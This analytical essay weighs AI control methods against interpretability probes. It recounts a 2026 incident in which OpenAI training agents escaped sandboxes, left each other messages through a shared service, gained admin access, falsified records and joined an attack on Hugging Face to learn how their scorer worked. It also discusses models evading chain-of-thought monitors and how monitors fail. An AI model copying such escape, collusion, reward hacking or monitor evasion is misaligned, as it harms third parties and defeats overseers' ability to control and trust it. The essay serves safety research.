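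Interpretability tools could help show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate at which they secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement. A researcher with access to the activations could run the trained o3 again with its test awareness suppressed. The training would look effective if the rate stayed near 0.4%, but if it rose back to 10%, most of the improvement probably came from o3 recognising the tests.

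Steering is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If a steered model still behaves perfectly, it may be well behaved, or it may still detect the test because its ability to do so doesn't depend entirely on the direction that researchers subtracted. A rise in misbehaviour is more informative, but researchers should check whether subtracting equally large vectors in other directions makes the model misbehave just as often. If so, the steering may only have damaged the model.

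The rate in real use could also be higher or lower than 8%, because customers use the model without steering and in situations that differ from the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's pragmatic approach, accepts the Sonnet result as more believable than the original 0%. But it criticizes the team for never explaining how a researcher would notice that a practical task like this one no longer reflected the real safety problem.

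Evaluation awareness affects some parts of control more than others. A red team that trains a model to attack the safeguards doesn't need the model to mistake the test for a real attack, as long as the model tries its best. But a company that gives its model a fake opportunity to escape, to see whether the model will take it, learns very little if the model recognizes that the opportunity is fake. Steering would help most with tests like this.

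Control's need for interpretability tools seems to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card (its published safety report), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The review adds that the earlier model already recognised many tests without saying so. Reading a model's output can't measure this unstated awareness, but reading its activations might.

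### Chains of thought that reveal less

For now, companies learn a lot about their models by reading what the models write as they reason. Greenblatt led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and later wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). As long as this text is informative, control researchers can work without examining models' internals for many purposes, as DeepMind's team did in the shutdown case.

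When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and when OpenAI told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI asked models to alter their written reasoning in particular ways across more than 13,000 tasks. When the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, while Astra managed it in 60.9%. A low score is the reassuring one, because a model that struggles to shape its reasoning can't easily hide things in it.

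Most of this evidence shows what Astra can do when asked. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits Nanda's argument that a model working on a long problem has to write its intermediate results somewhere. OpenAI still said the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and it is looking into monitoring activations as one of them.

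The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The review of its system card predicts that reading the chain of thought will soon have little value where it matters most. It accepts, though, that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the reasoning and the actions.

Changes in how companies build models could make their reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Such a model can do more computation between words, so it has less need to write down intermediate results. Several safety experts were alarmed, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), though they worried less about Astra itself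 than about other companies copying the method and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

As written reasoning becomes less useful, a probe becomes more valuable even if the probe itself doesn't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 80% of dangerous actions, and a probe catches half of those the monitor misses. Together they catch 90%, so the probe adds 10 percentage points. If the monitor's rate falls to 40% and the probe still catches half of what it misses, the probe adds 30 points, but the two together catch only 70%, so the company depends more on the probe and is less safe.

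The probe may also fall below 50%. Researchers often decide which training examples are deceptive by reading the model's chain of thought, so they will find it harder to build and check probes when that text reveals less. A model that does most of its reasoning in activations may also represent its plans differently from the models studied so far. Google DeepMind would like interpretability to provide a replacement for the chain of thought, such as a tool that translates hidden reasoning into ordinary language. But the team doesn't know which of today's experimental models resemble future ones, which limits how much useful work anyone can do yet.

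### How much credit a probe should get

Greenblatt proposes that control researchers count a probe according to a separate estimate of its reliability. This is a middle course between ignoring the probe, as the exclusion rule did, and trusting whatever score it achieved in testing. It doesn't provide the end-to-end measurement that Google DeepMind found was missing, but it lets other people see the uncertain assumption and argue about it.

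The probe's detection rate has to be measured on the attacks that the other safeguards miss. For example, a red team makes 100 attacks, and a text monitor and human reviewers stop 80 of them. The probe detects 60 of the 100, but the other safeguards had already stopped 55 of those, so it catches only five of the remaining 20. The company should credit the probe with a detection rate of 25%, which lowers the attackers' success rate from 20% to 15%. Using the 60% figure would wrongly put the success rate at 8%.

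The 25% comes from models that a red team trained to attack, so the company should lower it further. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the probe works as well on a real schemer, and a 50% chance that it doesn't work at all, it should claim 12.5%. The attackers' success rate is then 17.5%.

Ideally, the people making the estimate would not have built the probe, and they would test it on kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in its training data. They would also have to repeat the work for each new model. The misuse probes in commercial products show that companies can collect enough examples to do this for dangerous requests. There is much less evidence on hidden behaviour. In the UK study, the deception probe worked on one of two sandbagging models. Even if those two had been a random sample, which they weren't, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probe's success rate would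 run from about 1% to 99%. A company that used the bottom of that range would give its probe almost no credit, which is close to what Redwood's exclusion rule did in 2024.

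## How AI developers combine containment, monitoring and evidence from internals

Since August 2026, OpenAI has run probes on every token (a word or part of a word) that its strongest models produce during training or testing with tools. Evidence from internals is therefore part of its safeguards, but its case for safety may not depend on that evidence. One way to check is to remove the probes from the argument and see whether it still holds. The same test works for containment, meaning the sandboxes and network restrictions that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, and much of what it has published about safety since then is a response to that failure.

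### What OpenAI was relying on in July

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. According to its technical report on the incident, each agent still had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and agents fetched the software they needed through a shared internal service.

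Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, which is 22% of the set, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. An agent that can't finish a task honestly and rarely gives up will try other things, and the shared service was one of the few things the agents could access. They discovered that they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 did, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and roughly 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

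Agents in separate sandboxes could communicate, and they also got past the restrictions on internet access. Both containment failures went through the same shared service, and OpenAI now says that every security goal needs several independent controls.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. By late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the weakness and resumed its cyber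 tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board by the next day. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

The incident supports control researchers on one important point, that developers can find weaknesses in a sandbox without knowing the agents' long-term goals. The danger came from what the agents were able to do, and a red team could have discovered beforehand that the sandbox was too weak.

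The June incident is less encouraging about what happens after someone catches a model. The responders had behavioural evidence, which Greenblatt thinks is the kind most likely to make a company act, and they let the run continue. OpenAI did eventually act because of the damage to another company, but a plan that counts catching the model as a success needs staff who understand what the evidence shows.

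The events of July weren't a fair test of control, though, because many of the measures that control researchers recommend weren't running. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and didn't cover all research runs. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later added its product set-up and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried it on. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, which already knew what it was looking for.

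### How investigators established the motive

Greenblatt investigated the agents' behaviour with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

They couldn't run new experiments, with either prompts or probes, on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their account of the motive therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI's own review also used text, covering the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs.

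METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning around the time they joined. An agent could have several. The most common ones, and a few others, were:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or a record of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
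| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the program that decided whether an agent had passed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers they hadn't reached by doing the task, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

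OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as cheating by finding solutions online. METR classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and as finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. OpenAI and METR may disagree less than it seems, since METR thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' chains of thought make it hard to believe an earlier report by Fortune (2026) that they might not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. That report appeared in late July, before anyone had published the agents' reasoning. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack on the company also said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was a proper part of its task, and many agents noted that it was out of scope. One acknowledged this and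 then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The actions alone could have had an innocent explanation, but the written reasoning made one much less plausible. This is a good argument for keeping reasoning readable. It offers weaker support for interpretability research, because the investigators learned the main motive without examining any activations.

But this method worked only because the agents wrote so freely. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, yet they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so models have had little reason to disguise them. A model that did so would leave a much less useful record, and OpenAI's newer models have more control over what they write.

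An agent's stated reason may also not be the real cause of its behavior. An agent that writes about helping its peers may be acting for that reason, or it may have done the same thing anyway. Someone with access to the model could test this by removing the peers' messages and running the task again. Internals might help too, if researchers could find what changed in the activations when the messages were removed.

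Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't notice Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Redwood's early control plans avoid this problem by having a weaker, trusted model do the checking. A weaker model might have struggled with these transcripts, since even Sol made errors that METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided.

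Readers can check less of the evidence than the investigators could. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase other excerpts. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

### Whether the agents were scheming

The agents certainly concealed things. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the ones METR found were small, obvious tests. Agents also often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on and found between three and six, none of which did.

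However, the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. The access they collected was a kind of power, but nearly all of them wanted it in order to pass a test or help others pass. Neither report shows any sign that they had been behaving well while waiting for an opportunity. This doesn't look like scheming in the strict sense, though some of it would count under the looser definition in *Scheming in the wild*.

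METR's evidence can't settle the question. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's searches could also have missed a few serious cases in such a large body of text.

OpenAI's findings about the training suggest a fairly ordinary cause, which is that it rewarded cheating. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one of the runs. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have stopped training from rewarding agents for breaking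 out of sandboxes. This part of the problem belongs to alignment research, and OpenAI diagnosed it by reading text.

How typical the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. If it launched 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Control researchers have reason to worry about the second figure, because it suggests companies can't count on copies of a model to restrain or report one another. Copies of a different model, Sol, also took part.

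None of this shows how either camp's methods would perform against a patient schemer. A monitor that catches agents that state their plans may miss one that doesn't. Investigators managed without internals in July, but that is no evidence that they could have done so if a model had been careful about what its reasoning revealed.

### OpenAI's argument since July

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk process to released models and, "in some cases", to models the company used internally. That wording does not clearly cover a research prototype that is still being tested. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the attack, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). This described how limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed. Both documents suggest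 that a safety argument made only at release comes too late.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed in August and set out three safeguards: alignment, security measures such as sandboxes, and monitoring. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered that evidence.

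In September it went further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. Many of them read like answers to July. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, developers should:

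- check training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them
- attack their own sandboxes with models taken from the training run
- keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them
- monitor runs live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically

Developers should track how often models recognise tests, and set a rate that would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, because training might then teach the model to hide things from monitors.

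OpenAI ideally wants the documentation to be a full safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. So far Greenblatt seems to have been right to doubt that companies would make high-assurance cases. Still, a leading company now says it uses safety cases of some kind, which makes Redwood's original interest in conservative arguments seem more practical than it did when Shlegeris gave up on it.

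OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training. OpenAI thinks that frontier training should have no live internet access. As a model gets wider access in deployment, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

The shift happens because a customer's coding agent needs access to files, and often the internet, to be useful, so nobody can seal it off as tightly as a training run. OpenAI's case is therefore less of a control argument, and depends more on alignment, once the model is deployed and has the most access. A scheming model that could fake good behaviour would do best to wait until then to act. OpenAI still monitors deployed models, including all internal use with tools, but a control researcher would want to know how much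 of the case that monitoring could support on its own.

### Taking away the probes

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), its internal monitoring begins with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. The reviewing model looks at reasoning and tool use, and the investigating agent can read a whole transcript, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

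Without the probes, the reviewing model would have to read everything, which would cost more. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. For $100,000 of daily work, that would be about $20,000, nearly ten times what the hypothetical company in the earlier screening example paid. The later stages evidently use much of the computing. If reading everything cost $50,000, as in that example, OpenAI could drop the probes and keep its conclusion by spending another $30,000 a day.

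On this view, the probes save money, and OpenAI need not claim that a low reading shows the model has good intentions. The claim that probes save money is much more modest than the one interpretability researchers once hoped to support.

The probes still matter to safety as long as the company doesn't spend the extra money, because they determine which activity reaches the other stages. A probe has many chances to detect an attack by hundreds of agents over several days, but it might have only one chance to detect a single act of sabotage. OpenAI's case therefore depends on internals most for rare, brief actions, the kind control researchers have worried about most.

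Redwood's check is to remove every probe from the argument. OpenAI's conclusion could still hold without them, but only if OpenAI changed its monitoring system to do what the probes do by another method.

### When containment fails

If a model escapes its sandbox, OpenAI's argument depends on how quickly people can stop it. The company replayed records of the July incident through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports.

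The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour would have been more than enough in July, but it may not be enough for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to take over UK AISI's hardened test network, so a 30-hour margin measured on July's agents could shrink a lot.

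The alert also has to reach someone while the company still controls the model. As long as an escaped agent is running on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI can read its activations and switch it off. OpenAI could do neither if the agent had copied itself elsewhere. In July, agents gained control over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed had affected the records its monitors and graders used, but a safety case would have to show that this wasn't luck. Storing the records where nobody can alter them would help.

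To test these safeguards, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. This is close to the control evaluation that Redwood proposed in 2024, with models as the red team. It is also vulnerable to sandbagging, where models deliberately underperform. Having human experts work alongside the models would make the results easier to trust.

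So OpenAI's claim can still hold if containment fails partially and someone notices early, but probably not if it fails completely. During training, the company doesn't yet trust alignment enough to make up for failed containment.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind treats control as a backup to alignment, and its interpretability team sees only a few uses for probes in control, so most of the company's plan should still work without them. If containment failed, the company would have alignment and monitoring left. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the company's policy in 2025 was for internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review the response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold. These bodies still need a standard for deciding whether a model's clean record reflects good alignment or the model recognising its tests.

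Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Such a case can draw on containment and monitoring, but would also naturally include evidence about the model's aims.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how evidence from a model's internals can enter such a case. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time in the steered tests, and leaving those tests out would have made it look safer.

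Redwood's check works for a probe that makes a safety case more reassuring. If the conclusion fails without the probe, the company knows it is relying on the probe. But an argument may pass the check because the company has left out its only sign of trouble. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the internals evidence was reassuring or worrying before setting it aside. If containment then failed, the 8% would matter much more than it did while the model was in a sandbox.
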